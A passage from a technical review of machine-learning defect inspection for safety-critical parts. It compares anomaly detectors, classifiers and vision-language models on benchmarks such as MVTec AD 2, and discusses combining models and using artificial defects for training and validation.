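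Image size probably matters more. The researchers shrank each high-resolution test image to 392 pixels, which can erase a small defect. In published results they cite, PatchCore's AU-PRO score on the hidden test images rose from 29% to 42% when the input grew from 256 to 512 pixels. AU-PRO is roughly the average share of each defect that a model marks, over all thresholds that wrongly mark up to 5% of good pixels. INP-Former, the newer method, scored 35% on the same images with its default settings, below PatchCore's score at 512 pixels.

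An annual competition called VAND has produced much better results. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) report on the 2025 round in *From Benchmarks to Reality*. One entry, *SuperAD* (2025), is essentially PatchCore with features from DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images. For the 2026 round, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) developed it further in *SuperADD*, using the newer DINOv3. The scores below are F1 over pixels, averaged over the eight objects:

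| Method | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Most of the F1 gap between PatchCore and EfficientAD in the table probably comes from a badly placed threshold for PatchCore. At 512 pixels, PatchCore has a slightly higher AU-PRO (42% against 40%), a measure that does not depend on the threshold. SuperAD's score, by contrast, is too high because of how its thresholds were chosen. According to Roming and colleagues, its developers set them using test images with labelled defects, which a method trained only on good parts is not supposed to need. SuperADD sets its threshold from good training images and uses the same settings for every object.

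It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the stronger features, because SuperADD also cuts each image into overlapping tiles to work at a higher resolution, varies the brightness of its training images and joins fragments of a detected scratch. In *MATCH* (2026), a method that combines several views of an object, a small version of DINOv3 gave no clear gain over WideResNet. AnomalyDINO is another detector that compares patches using DINO-family features. In *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, Tao and Choi (2026) group it with methods that rely on general pretrained features because they have no geometric model of the part to check against.

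Scores also differ widely between objects, which the averages do not show. Under the training lighting, SuperADD scored 88% on fabric, 56% on sheet metal and 12% on cans, and its score on cans fell to 0.4% under mixed lighting. The shiny metal objects are the more relevant comparison for engine parts. A low pixel-level score does not always mean that a defective part was missed, since marking a third of a scratch is enough to raise an alarm, but such partial marking is unlikely to explain a score of 0.4%.

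The MVTec AD 2 dataset contains only eight objects, none of them an engine or reactor part. *ISP-AD*, which presents a dataset of screen-printed surfaces, points out that most public datasets also favour ideal imaging conditions, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be in a factory.

### Where the assumption fails

A flaw much smaller than a patch may hardly change the patch's features. If a 224-pixel image covers 100 mm of metal, neighbouring grid positions are about 3.6 mm apart, and a crack 0.05 mm wide is about a tenth of a pixel across. Penetrant dye helps by making the crack look wider and brighter. Higher resolution also helps, but it slows the model. INP-Former ran 3.4 times slower on MVTec AD when Liang and Osorio Rivera doubled the width and height of its input.

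INP-Former had more trouble with small defects than with large ones. Researchers had expected the reverse, since a large defect leaves less good material for the model's prototypes to describe. They set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the good test images, and only 64% of the 250 MVTec AD images with the smallest defects scored above it, even though the model has an AUROC of 99.7%. The analysis pooled 15 products that differ in difficulty as well as in defect size, so size may not explain every miss.

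How easily a defect is detected depends on its contrast with its surroundings as well as its size. SuperADD detected very small defects in rice and walnuts but often missed thin scratches on cans and sheet metal. Roming and colleagues note that some of the defects on the cans are barely visible to the human eye.

Checking an image patch by patch can miss an absent component, because every patch can look normal. MVTec built another collection, MVTec LOCO, to test this. Its 3,644 images cover five kinds of object. Some defects are structural, such as scratches and dents, and others are "logical", meaning the image breaks a rule about what should be present or where.

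PatchCore is poorly suited to logical defects because it compares each patch with the whole bank, regardless of position. A correct screw in the wrong place still has a close match in the bank, as the undrilled hole did in the worked example. PaDiM, an older method, keeps a separate description of normal appearance for each position, but this requires every part to line up in the image. SuperADD has the same weakness as PatchCore and often failed to detect empty vials and broken-off pieces of wall plugs. Its tiles may make this worse because they limit how much of the image the network processes at once. Roming and colleagues introduced this limit partly to stop false alarms in empty areas.

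A camera system inspecting a safety-critical part does not have to learn such rules from photographs, because the manufacturer has a design model of the part. Tao and Choi describe systems that use a design model to draw the expected view and compare it with the camera image. This could detect a missing hole directly, but not discoloured metal, which has the right shape.

Undetected defects in the training parts can do disproportionate harm, because step 4 of PatchCore preferentially keeps unusual vectors. In the worked example, suppose one of the training parts had contained the overheated patch at (0, 2.4). PatchCore would have kept it as the third vector, ahead of the tool mark. The next overheated hole with the same features would then score 0, while the good part's tool mark would score 1.99 and raise a false alarm. A real bank is large enough to include the tool mark too, but it would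 still keep the defect. SuperADD also prioritises vectors with few close neighbours.

Chen (2026) tested detectors on a version of MVTec LOCO with defects mixed into the training images and found that ordinary methods performed significantly worse. The Pensacola hub had passed inspection, so it could have entered a training set as a good part. Engineers can reduce this risk by examining the most isolated vectors in the bank before they use it. This is much quicker than checking every training image, but it depends on someone recognising the defect.

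The last hard case is a harmless change that moves the features as far as a defect would. Ageing lamps, a new camera or a supplier whose castings have a different but acceptable finish can alter every patch in the image. EfficientAD's F1 score on MVTec AD 2 fell by almost half under mixed lighting, while SuperADD's fell by about 5%. SuperADD multiplies the brightness of its training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, so they include good parts that look somewhat darker or lighter. This technique works for changes that engineers expect and can imitate.

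What counts as normal depends on the product, so a model trained on some products can fail on others. Liang and Osorio Rivera took an INP-Former model trained on the Real-IAD image collection and tested it on the products in VisA without retraining. Its AUROC was 51%, almost the same as guessing. After they retrained about 5% of the model's parameters on good VisA images, its AUROC rose to 94%.

A new supplier should be an easier case than a new product, and PatchCore needs few good examples to start again. On MVTec AD it averaged 84% AUROC with one good image per product, 91% with five and 98% with 50. But each new normal variation that engineers add to its memory bank makes similar defects harder to detect. Engineers also have to judge correctly whether the change is harmless, which the anomaly score doesn't measure and which Pratt & Whitney got wrong with Volvo's new drill.

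### Inspection by vision-language models

A vision-language model handles images and text together, so an engineer can describe what a good part looks like, or state a rule such as "each bolt must have a washer", instead of collecting images. WinCLIP, an early method of this kind, compares each region of an image with phrases describing damaged and undamaged objects. Newer models can also answer questions about the image and explain what looks wrong, which would help an inspector decide how to respond to an alarm.

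In principle, being able to apply a written rule should help a model detect logical defects. The 2025 VAND competition had a track for this, in which vision-language models received a few good images per object from MVTec LOCO. Heckler-Kram and colleagues report that the best entries clearly beat the earlier baselines.

The advantage over PatchCore is less clear on ordinary defects. *DriftAD* (2026) compares several methods on MVTec AD, each given only two good images per product. Averaged over the 15 products, pixel-level AUROC is 93.3% for PatchCore and 96.0% for WinCLIP. Almost all of that gap comes from the wire grid, on which PatchCore scored 63%. Without the grid, the averages are 95.5% and 95.8%. PatchCore was better on metal nuts (95% against 91%), and WinCLIP was better on screws (95% against 90%). DriftAD, the newest method in the comparison, also uses text and averages about 97%.

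General models with no training in inspection do much worse, according to figures that Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results, listed in March 2026. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an AUROC of 57.5% at locating defects on MVTec AD and an accuracy of 73.8%. If that accuracy covers the whole test set, it is barely better than the 73% a system would get by flagging every image, since 1,258 of the 1,725 test images show a defect.

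Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, and the version tested has only 7 billion parameters, so the result is a poor guide to the large models available in late 2026. Further training for inspection raised this version's AUROC to 75.6%. A version with 3 billion parameters reached 70.6% after the same kind of training, well above the larger model's score before that training.

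## Choosing between the two kinds of model, or using both

A builder choosing a model can count the real examples of each defect type, consider whether the list of types could be incomplete, and assess the consequences of a missed defect and of a false call. These factors often favour running a classifier and an anomaly detector side by side, though this helps less when both tend to miss the same defects.

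### Counting examples of each type

A total count of defective images can be misleading, because some types of defect may improve a classifier more than others. The experiments in *ISP-AD* used screen-printed car trim with small "point" defects, such as scratches, and larger "area" defects, such as streaks from the blade that spreads the ink. A classifier trained on good images and artificial point-like defects found 62% of the 74 defective test images taken under one kind of lighting. Adding nine real area defects to the training data raised this to 92%, but adding nine real point defects raised it only to 66%. Each figure comes from one random selection of defects, and the researchers set thresholds using the test images. Still, the gap makes sense, because 23 of the original classifier's 28 misses were area defects.

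*Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues, 2024) uses 5,000 production-line photographs from the car-parts maker Valeo. They show a small electrical component with two soldered wires, with more than 20 types of defect. A classifier trained with 100 defective images had an AUROC of 79%, compared with 88% for PatchCore and 89% for EfficientAD, which were both trained without any. With 1,000 defective images, the classifier reached 95%. If the defective images were spread evenly over 20 types, these two training sets would have five and 50 images per type.

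### The McMaster simulation

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, McMaster University, 2026) examines how many labelled defects are needed before they become useful for training. It uses artificial data so that the number of faulty examples can be varied freely. Each example is a list of two or ten numbers, which stand for features already extracted from a part. Good examples form three clusters in a line. Faulty examples form a ring around the middle cluster when there are two features, and the equivalent of a hollow ball when there are ten.

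The sound and faulty groups overlap, so even the best possible detector would make errors. At a false-call rate of 1%, it would miss 7.4% of faulty cases when using two features and 15% when using ten.

The researchers compared 14 methods. Six learned from good cases only, four were classifiers trained on labelled cases, and four were semi-supervised, here meaning that they combined the two approaches. Training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 cases, with 0.05% to 20% of them faulty. Each test set had 40,960 cases, half of them faulty.

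The table shows one method of each kind on the ten-feature problem, where 0.5% of the training cases are faulty. Each range covers the middle 95% of the simulation results. kNN scores a case by its distance from nearby good cases, much as PatchCore does with patches. XGBOD feeds the scores of several such detectors into a classifier. SVM is an ordinary classifier.

| Training cases (faulty) | kNN, good cases only | XGBOD, semi-supervised | SVM, classifier |
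| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (5) | 95.4–97.5% | 87.0–96.3% | 35.5–92.2% |
| 2,000 (10) | 96.5–97.5% | 88.5–97.1% | 51.4–95.1% |
| 5,000 (25) | 96.8–97.4% | 94.7–97.7% | 91.7–96.7% |
| 10,000 (50) | 96.9–97.4% | 96.7–98.1% | 94.8–97.5% |

*AUROC on new cases*

Methods trained only on good cases performed best when there were fewer than about 20 faulty examples. Methods that used labels improved sharply as faulty examples were added, and the best of them caught up at about 30 to 50. Semi-supervised methods took the lead between 30 and 40 examples when the data had ten features, while ordinary classifiers took it between 20 and 50 when there were two, depending on the size of the training set. The lead was small. At 50 examples, the top of XGBOD's range was less than a point above the top of kNN's, and the bottom was slightly lower than kNN's. The larger benefit of more examples was that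 methods using labels stopped failing badly.

In the simulations, extra good cases rarely made a statistically significant difference. But the simulated good cases always came from the same three clusters, so this result may not carry over to a factory, where new lamps and suppliers keep adding kinds of normal variation.

Wheat and colleagues also tested what happens when a builder tries all 14 methods and keeps the best. They split each training set into five parts and tried the methods on one part at a time, so with five faulty examples each trial contained only one. In the two-feature problem, the chosen method's AUROC on new cases ranged from 1.6 points above its trial score to 47.6 points below. With 50 faulty examples, the largest drop was 3.7 points. A builder with only a few defects would therefore do better to choose a simple, well-tested detector in advance and save the defects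 for testing it.

The crossover at 30 to 50 examples is only a rough guide, because it comes from synthetic feature vectors, not images. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that supervised models overtook unsupervised ones on industrial sensor records after five to seven recorded failures. *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System* (2024) found that a classifier in an astronomy task needed 40 to 57 labelled anomalies to reach even 95% of the best unsupervised method's scores. In *ADBench* (2022), the benchmark the McMaster team built on, most semi-supervised methods overtook unsupervised ones when 1% of the anomalies were labelled, and most supervised methods did so at 10%. But 1% could mean five examples or 500, and the simulation suggests that the number of labelled examples matters more than the percentage.

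The simulation also does not test how a model handles unseen defect types, because the faulty cases in training and testing come from the same distribution. The ring consists of about 200 small clusters, so 50 examples leave most of them empty, but a model can learn the ring's regular shape from only part of it. There is no reason to assume that real defect types, such as burnt drill holes, pores and scratches, share a regular shape in the same way.

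### Whether the list of types can be complete

*ISP-AD* questions whether factories need to prepare for every conceivable defect. In screen printing, engineers often know the possible causes of defects before they have examples, so new defects should look like something the process can plausibly produce. This argument is reasonable for a stable process and a cheap product, but it is weaker for engine parts. In the Pensacola case, engineers had foreseen the cause but not the defect.

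A factory can use its own defect records to estimate roughly how likely its next defect is to be of a new type. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains that the Good–Turing estimate of this chance is proportional to the number of types seen exactly once. In its simplest form, the estimate is that number divided by the total number of defects recorded. If a factory has recorded 120 pores, 60 scratches, 15 dents and five other types once each, the chance that its next defect will be of a new type is about 5/200, or 2.5%.

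*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from defect types with no examples to those with too few. This is useful for choosing a model, because a type with two examples is almost as hard for a classifier as a type with none.

The rule is valid only if future defects come from the same process as past ones, and a new drill or supplier can change that process suddenly. It also depends on inspectors recording odd defects as new types. The marks in the Pensacola hole were on an accepted part, so they would not have entered the count. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. For a part whose failure can kill people, a builder should assume the list is incomplete and keep a detector trained on good parts, however many labelled defects accumulate.

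### What a miss and a false call cost

Whether missed defects or false calls matter more depends on what happens after the model decides. In one arrangement that Wheat and colleagues describe, parts that pass go straight to the customer, so missed defects matter more. In the other, a second inspection catches what the first one missed, but the factory scraps everything the first one flags, so false calls matter more.

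Inspection of safety-critical parts usually resembles the first arrangement, in which an inspector checks the flagged parts. A false call then takes a few minutes to check and may reduce the inspector's trust in the system. Suppose a second model would flag five more good parts per 1,000 and catch one more defective part per 100,000. At ten minutes per check, inspectors would spend about 83 more hours for each extra defective part caught. That time is well worth spending to catch a defective fan hub, but not a scratched shaver.

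*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the two kinds of model in series to inspect the printing on Philips shavers. EfficientAD first decides whether the printing is abnormal. If it is, a classifier either names the defect, which helps engineers find the cause, or refers an unclear case to a person. The team has not yet tested the full system. The classifier never examines a part that EfficientAD passes, so it cannot catch a known defect that EfficientAD misses.

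### Flagging a part if either model objects

Running the models in parallel removes that weakness. Both examine every part, and the system flags a part if either one objects.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of good parts and the anomaly detector 1%. Out of 10,000 good parts, the classifier flags 50 and the detector 100. A system that flags a part when either model does will flag at least 100 of them, or 1%, which happens when the detector also flags all of the classifier's 50. It will flag at most 150, or 1.5%, which happens when the two groups do not overlap. If the errors are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.495%.

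The detection rate has similar limits. It is at least that of the better model and at most the sum of the two, capped at 100%. The individual rates in this example are hypothetical:

| Defects | Classifier alone | Detector alone | Either, full overlap | Either, independent | Either, least overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known types | 95% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Unseen types | 10% | 60% | 60% | 64% | 70% |

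Even with full overlap, the pair matches the better model on both known and unseen types, and nobody has to know in advance which kind of defect will appear. But the pair also makes more false calls than either model alone, so a fair test compares it with each model at the same overall false-call rate. The detector alone would also catch more defects if its threshold were lowered until it flagged 1.5% of good parts.

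Baitieva and colleagues made such a comparison on the Valeo images. With every method set to find 95% of the defective parts, the classifier trained on 1,000 defects wrongly flagged 32.8% of the good ones. Combining the classifier with four anomaly detectors reduced this to 16.4%, and combining it with EfficientAD alone reduced it to 19.4%. The test included 165 parts with defect types absent from training, such as burnt wires. The classifier scored these parts relatively low, while the classifier combined with PatchCore scored them about as high as known defects.

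This is good evidence that the two kinds of model complement each other, but it does not directly test the rule of flagging a part whenever either model flags it. Another model, trained on known defects, merged the scores, and it could in principle learn to give no weight to a detector that is useful only for unseen types. A false-call rate of 16.4% would also produce more false calls than most inspection shops could handle.

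### Blind spots that two models share

Using both models helps little if they miss the same defects. Suppose each model misses 10% of flaws. If the misses are independent, both models miss only 1%. Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws are faint, and that each model misses half of the faint ones and none of the others. Each model still misses 10% overall, but if their misses are independent among the faint flaws, both miss a quarter of those, or 5% of all flaws. If they rely on the same features and miss exactly the same faint flaws, both miss 10% of all flaws and the second model adds nothing. A builder can estimate the overlap by counting the test defects that both models miss, including defects of types withheld from the classifier's training.

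Shared pretrained features are one likely cause of overlap. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) attributes its detector's misses on low-contrast defects to features learned from ImageNet, and *ISP-AD* suggests the same cause for small defects that EfficientAD missed. Both explanations were made after the fact, without controlled tests. The Valeo result also shows that starting from the same pretrained network does not remove the whole gain, since the classifier and most of the detectors there did so.

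Changing the design of the second network may help less than changing its training data. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two different networks trained on ImageNet shared more errors than two copies of the same network trained on different image collections. Changing the training method may not be enough either. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained without labels failed on the same images as networks trained with them. Both studies used everyday pictures, so the size of the effect for images of metal parts is unknown.

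The classifier and the detector also usually learn from the same good parts, so an overlooked defect among them can mislead both.

Adding many more models does not solve the problem. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detectors on 25 years of sensor data from a French nuclear plant, looking for signs that debris was clogging its water intakes. Most detectors caught the obvious clusters of events, but hardly any caught the isolated ones. Many also raised the same false alarms, two of which coincided with planned reactor shutdowns.

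If two models use the same camera, neither can find defects that the camera cannot detect. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sensor Object Anomaly Detection*, examined 15 products with a colour camera, an infrared camera and a laser scanner. Of the handmade defects, 9.2% were visible only in infrared and 4.3% only in the laser scan, so no model could have found at least 13.5% of them from the colour images alone. Average AUROC rose from 91.1% with the colour camera to 94.8% with infrared added and 96.1% with all three sensors.

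Adding a second sensor can also make detection worse. On metal nuts, AUROC fell from 97.6% with the colour camera alone to 76.9% when Li and colleagues combined its scores with the infrared scores. Rejecting a part whenever either system flagged it would have kept the colour camera's detections, but it would also have added the infrared system's false calls.

### Matching the situation to the model

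The counts below are rough, and a builder should confirm the choice on real parts.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 20 real examples of each type | Anomaly detector, with the known defects saved for testing |
| About 30 to 50 or more examples of some types, and others may appear | Both in parallel, with a person checking every flagged part |
| Plenty of examples of every type, a stable process, and misses that cost little | Classifier alone |
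| The factory needs the cause of each defect, and the detector already finds the known types reliably | Detector first, then a classifier to name the defect |
| Both models miss the same test defects | A second model with different training data or features |
| Some defects do not show in the image | Different lighting or another kind of sensor |

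## Making artificial defects for training and testing

Developers who have too few examples of a defect type can sometimes make artificial ones. Even crude imitations are fine for training if a model trained on them finds more real cracks than one trained without them. In validation, the test that decides whether a system is good enough to use, artificial defects stand in for real ones. If they are easier to find than real cracks, the measured detection rate will be too high, and the error won't be visible in the test result.

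### Four ways to make a defect

| Method | Procedure | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in a mock-up | Technicians machine slots or grow cracks in a copy of the part, then scan it | High, and each mock-up tends to suit one inspection | Slots may not look like cracks, and there are few separate flaws |
| Implanted signals | Software copies recorded flaw signals into clean scans | Low per image, once someone has a real flaw to record | Thousands of images come from a handful of flaws |
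| Physics simulation | Software calculates the echo from a described flaw | Computing time, plus checks against real flaws | Too little noise and natural variation |
| Image editing or generation | Software pastes in patches or noise, or an image model draws the defect | Usually seconds or less per image | The defect looks wrong, or is of a kind that does not occur |

Real flaws from service would be better than any of these, but few exist. *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (Lindgren, US Air Force Research Laboratory) explains that when inspectors start to find flaws in a structure, engineers modify or replace it before many more can develop. Flawed parts from nuclear plants may also be contaminated, which makes them hard to work with.

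Mock-ups, such as the Oak Ridge test pieces, are the usual substitute for parts with real defects. Tests on the Oak Ridge pieces showed that realistic cracks are not always better training examples than saw cuts.

### Implanting three cracks in 20,000 images

Signal implantation makes a few expensive flaws go further. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, used it to train a network to find cracks beside a weld in a stainless-steel pipe:

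1. A Finnish company, Trueflaw, grew three thermal fatigue cracks in the pipe's inner surface. They were 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep.
2. The team scanned the weld with ultrasound and kept the data from the angle at which the cracks were clearest.
3. Software compared the readings over each crack, point by point, with readings from clean metal. It kept the difference as the crack's signal.
4. The team removed the cracks from the scan to leave a clean background.
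5. The software put the crack signals back in new places, often weakened to imitate smaller cracks.
6. It also copied pieces of clean scan from one place to another. Traces of editing therefore appeared in images without cracks too, and the network could not use them to tell the two groups apart.

In a simplified example, three neighbouring readings are 12, 60 and 31 over a crack, and 10, 12 and 11 over clean metal. Subtracting the clean readings from the crack readings gives the crack's signal, which is 2, 48 and 20. Halving the signal gives 1, 24 and 10. Adding this to clean readings of 14, 9 and 13 from elsewhere on the weld gives 15, 33 and 23, the readings for the new artificial crack.

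The team made 20,000 images this way to train the network and check its progress. They then tested the network on 200 new images, 86 of which had cracks. It found every crack and made no false calls.

Three experienced inspectors examined the same 200 images. Their a90/95, the crack size found at least 90% of the time with 95% statistical confidence, ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 mm. Virkkunen and colleagues reported 0.9 mm for the network and called its performance superhuman. However, the network missed no cracks, and the usual calculation does not work without misses, so 0.9 mm is just the size of the smallest crack in the test. The best inspector in an earlier group, working on similar images, had reached 1 mm.

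A larger problem is that the test cracks came from the same three originals as the training cracks, on the same weld. The result shows that the network can recognise altered copies of three cracks against the background it was trained on, but it is little evidence that the network would detect a fourth crack. Virkkunen and colleagues call three flaws "clearly insufficient" to capture natural variation, and point out that a standard for such tests requires 30. In a shorter account of the work, *Flaw Detection in Ultrasonic Data Using Deep Learning*, Virkkunen and Koskinen (2019) warn against using the network as it stands for real inspections. Trueflaw, which made the cracks and the implanting software, also contributed the first version of the network.

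Step 5 has a weakness of its own because it assumes that detection depends mostly on the strength of the echo, so that a weakened echo from a deep crack can represent a shallow one. Flaw size and signal strength are only loosely related. Lindgren cites eddy current inspections, which find cracks by their effect on electric currents in the metal. In these inspections, signals from flaws of the same size differed by more than 20% of the full screen height. In ultrasound, the shape of a crack's path and the stress pressing its faces together both affect the echo, so a large crack can return a weak signal if it is tightly closed.

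### Simulated flaws and Lindgren's objection

Simulation does not need a physical flaw. An engineer describes the part, the probe and the flaw, and a program such as CIVA calculates the echo. The engineer can then change the flaw's depth or angle without making another test piece.

Simulation tends to leave out the noise in real scans. *GANs and alternative methods of synthetic noise generation for domain adaption* (2023) reports that, for ultrasonic images of composite parts, simulation alone did not give representative training data because it reproduced noise poorly. The researchers therefore tried four ways of making more realistic images from the simulated echoes, and compared how well the resulting classifiers did on real images. For cracks, Pyle (2022), in *Domain adapted deep learning*, instead tries domain adaptation, which adjusts a network trained on one kind of data (here, simulated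 echoes) to work on a related kind (here, real measurements).

Lindgren objects that a simulation must include every factor that affects detection, and that there are many. Even a simple joint between two fastened sheets of metal has up to 22, covering the equipment, the flaw and the structure. They include the tilt of the fastener hole, the presence of a shim and the stress from assembly. If each factor had only two settings, there would be more than four million combinations. A well-designed study needs far fewer runs, but it still has to include the factors that interact. Some factors also change as the aircraft ages.

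Lindgren therefore wants engineers to check simulations against a good amount of real data that covers the full range of conditions they expect. The article applies this rule even to simulated data used only for training. That seems stricter than necessary if the builder has enough real flaws for a separate test, because the test will show whether the training worked. The rule is sensible when real flaws are too scarce for such a test, which is often why the builder turned to simulation.

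The nuclear industry would like a cheaper alternative to mock-ups and simulation. *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* (Watson, 2026), a slide deck from the Electric Power Research Institute, describes a planned 12-month project to generate ultrasonic data with a neural network for flaws such as corrosion and machined notches. Watson says that validating new inspection technologies, including AI models, can take several petabytes of data. He promises realistic output, but the proposed checks, such as measuring the error in an echo's timing and strength, need a trusted echo for comparison, and no such echo exists when the network extrapolates to flaws that nobody has scanned or simulated.

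### Drawn defects in *ISP-AD*

Photographs are easier to alter than ultrasonic scans. CutPaste, like DRA's pseudo head, pastes a piece of an image of a good part somewhere else. DRAEM shapes blobs with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, and fills them with textures from unrelated photographs.

*ISP-AD*, whose printed car trim appeared in the previous section, aimed for artificial defects closer to real scratches and fibres. Its program draws a wandering line on a good image, gives the line a random texture and discards the result if the defect is too faint to see. *ISP-AD* put these defects into half of the training images. It also replaced each training image with a real defective one with a probability of 1/32, or about four in every batch of 128, which kept the few real defects from dominating.

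The table shows results for one network under dark-field lighting. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both misses and false calls. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.

| Defects used in training | Score on real defects |
| --- | --- |
| 10 real | 0.70 |
| Artificial only | 0.81 |
| Artificial and 10 real | 0.91 |
| 172 real | 0.91 |
| Artificial and 172 real | 0.96 |

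A network trained on artificial defects and ten real ones performed as well as one trained on 172 real defects alone. With only artificial defects, the detection rate was 77% and the false-call rate was 0.7%. Adding ten real defects raised detection to 84% and cut false calls to 0.1%. Adding all 172 instead raised detection to 96%, with false calls at 0.2%. Artificial defects also helped four other networks a lot when they had only ten real ones, but two of the four gained nothing from them when they had all 172.

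Under bright-field lighting, the benefit disappeared sooner. Once the classifier had about 36 real defects, training on them alone gave scores above 0.98, slightly better than any mixture. The team suggests that the defects were more distinct under this lighting and that the test set had little variety. The team also used the test images to decide when to stop training, which probably makes all these scores somewhat too high.

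Artificial defects are therefore most useful at the start, before real ones accumulate. Under two of the three kinds of lighting, the classifier trained only on artificial defects beat four detectors that were also trained without real defects.

### Defects from image generators

General image models can now draw a defect from a written description. In *MIRAGE*, Hu, Borsatti and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of good products to ChatGPT 5 and asked it to describe ten realistic defects for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image then added these defects to good images, and another model discarded images that did not match the description. The team trained a network on good images and 100 generated images per product, then tested it on real defects.

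| Source of training defects | AUROC, MVTec AD | AUROC, VisA | Share of realism votes won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRAGE | 81% | 74% | 67% |
| RealNet | 78% | 68% | 34% |
| GLASS | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| AnomalyAny | 65% | 59% | 59% |

The last column shows the votes of 31 people who chose the more realistic of two images, with ties left out. Photographs of real defects won 74% of their votes. MIRAGE came first in both realism and detection, but the other methods show no simple link between the two. People found AnomalyAny's defects far more convincing than GLASS's, yet the network trained on AnomalyAny's did worst at detection.

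These detection scores are also low. PatchCore reached 99.1% on MVTec AD without training on any defects. The MIRAGE experiment used a plain network because its purpose was to compare sources of data, and a better design would narrow the gap. Even so, the network trained on realistic pictures did not work well on every product. It scored 96% on metal nuts but 47% on zips, which is slightly worse than guessing.

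In *FLASH*, Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026) use artificial defects only to choose the detector's threshold, not to train it. An image model generates a few defects for each product, and software cuts them out, checks them and pastes them onto many other good images. This avoids generating every picture from scratch.

Das and colleagues tested five detectors on MVTec AD 2. F1 for whole images averaged 77% with thresholds set using FLASH, 68% with Perlin noise, and 82% with the real test defects, which no factory would have in advance. SuperADD, the strongest detector, did slightly better with noise (79.1%) than with FLASH (78.1%), and scored 83.6% with real defects. When marking defective pixels, it scored 38% with FLASH, 19% with noise and 52% with real defects.

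FLASH is less convincing for engine parts for two reasons. On sheet metal, its pixel score was 7%, compared with 36% with real defects. The method also starts from a file that lists the types of defect for each product. Although the method uses no pictures of real defects, the file provides useful hints about what to draw.

### Defects that nobody can describe

All of these methods require someone to decide what defect to make. A technician chooses which crack to grow, or an engineer enters a crack's dimensions into a simulator. Engineers can therefore add examples of a scarce type, or create the first examples of a type they know about and have never photographed, but they cannot deliberately make examples of a type that nobody has foreseen.

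Prompting a language model may add defects to the list, but MIRAGE prompts it for defects that could plausibly occur, so it might miss damage like that in the Pensacola hub, which had not seemed plausible to the engineers. Even known defects can be hard to imitate. The *ISP-AD* program could not draw the streaks left by the ink blade, and Volvo had great trouble reproducing the Pensacola damage.

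A model may not need artificial defects that match the real ones. Training on enough varied disturbances, even unrealistic ones, may enable it to detect any local departure from a good surface. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) offer some of the best evidence for this in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*. They studied reusable factory crates, which pick up harmless wear as well as real damage.

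The same Perlin noise gave very different results depending on how the model used it. A classifier that learned noise patches as examples of "defective" reached an AUROC of 65% on real defects. Three anomaly detection methods that use noise to learn the boundary of normal appearance, including DRAEM, reached 87% to 90%, about the same as the classifier when it trained with a tenth of the real defects (88%). Replacing Perlin noise with any of nine other patterns, even a checkerboard, made no reliable difference to the two methods tested with them.

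To see how unrealistic the defects were, Wahyudi and colleagues compared two directions in the space of image features. One, d_real, points from the average good image to the average real defect. The other, d_syn, is the average change that an artificial defect makes to a good image. The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖)

An angle of 0° means that artificial and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the changes are unrelated. The angle was 73° for the crates, compared with only 23° between two halves of the real defects. The three anomaly detection methods still worked, even though the artificial defects looked little like the real ones.

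For the textured surfaces in MVTec AD, the angle was 42°, and the classifier trained only on artificial defects scored 99.5%. A builder who had tested this method on those images would have greatly overestimated how well it would work on the crates.

The study does not show how much the noise contributed, because it includes no versions of the three methods trained without noise. Other results are mixed. In *ISP-AD*, GLASS, which also trains on artificial anomalies, had the highest AUROC of four detectors under dark-field lighting (99.5%) but only the third highest under bright-field lighting (87.4%, against 92.4% for the best). Simulated defects added nothing measurable to Open3D-AD. Varied noise is easy enough to add that it is worth trying, but a builder should compare the detector with and without it on real defects. Varied noise is also unlikely to help with detecting a missing hole.

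### Showing that a test defect is a fair substitute

For validation, a builder needs evidence that the system finds artificial defects about as often as real ones of the same type and size. A realistic appearance is weaker evidence than it seems. *ISP-AD* reports a statistical distance of 54 to 57 between its artificial and real point defects under dark-field lighting, close to the distance of about 54 between two sets of real ones. Yet the classifier trained only on artificial defects missed 22 real defects, 16 of them point defects. The paper cautions that the distance measure is unreliable with so few real examples.

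A more direct check is to run the finished system on every available real flaw and on artificial versions matched for size and position, then compare the scores. This works only if the real flaws were kept out of training. If the artificial flaws consistently score higher, the test is too easy. The comparison should also include difficult cases such as tightly closed cracks. Lindgren points out that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss rather than the smallest it can find.

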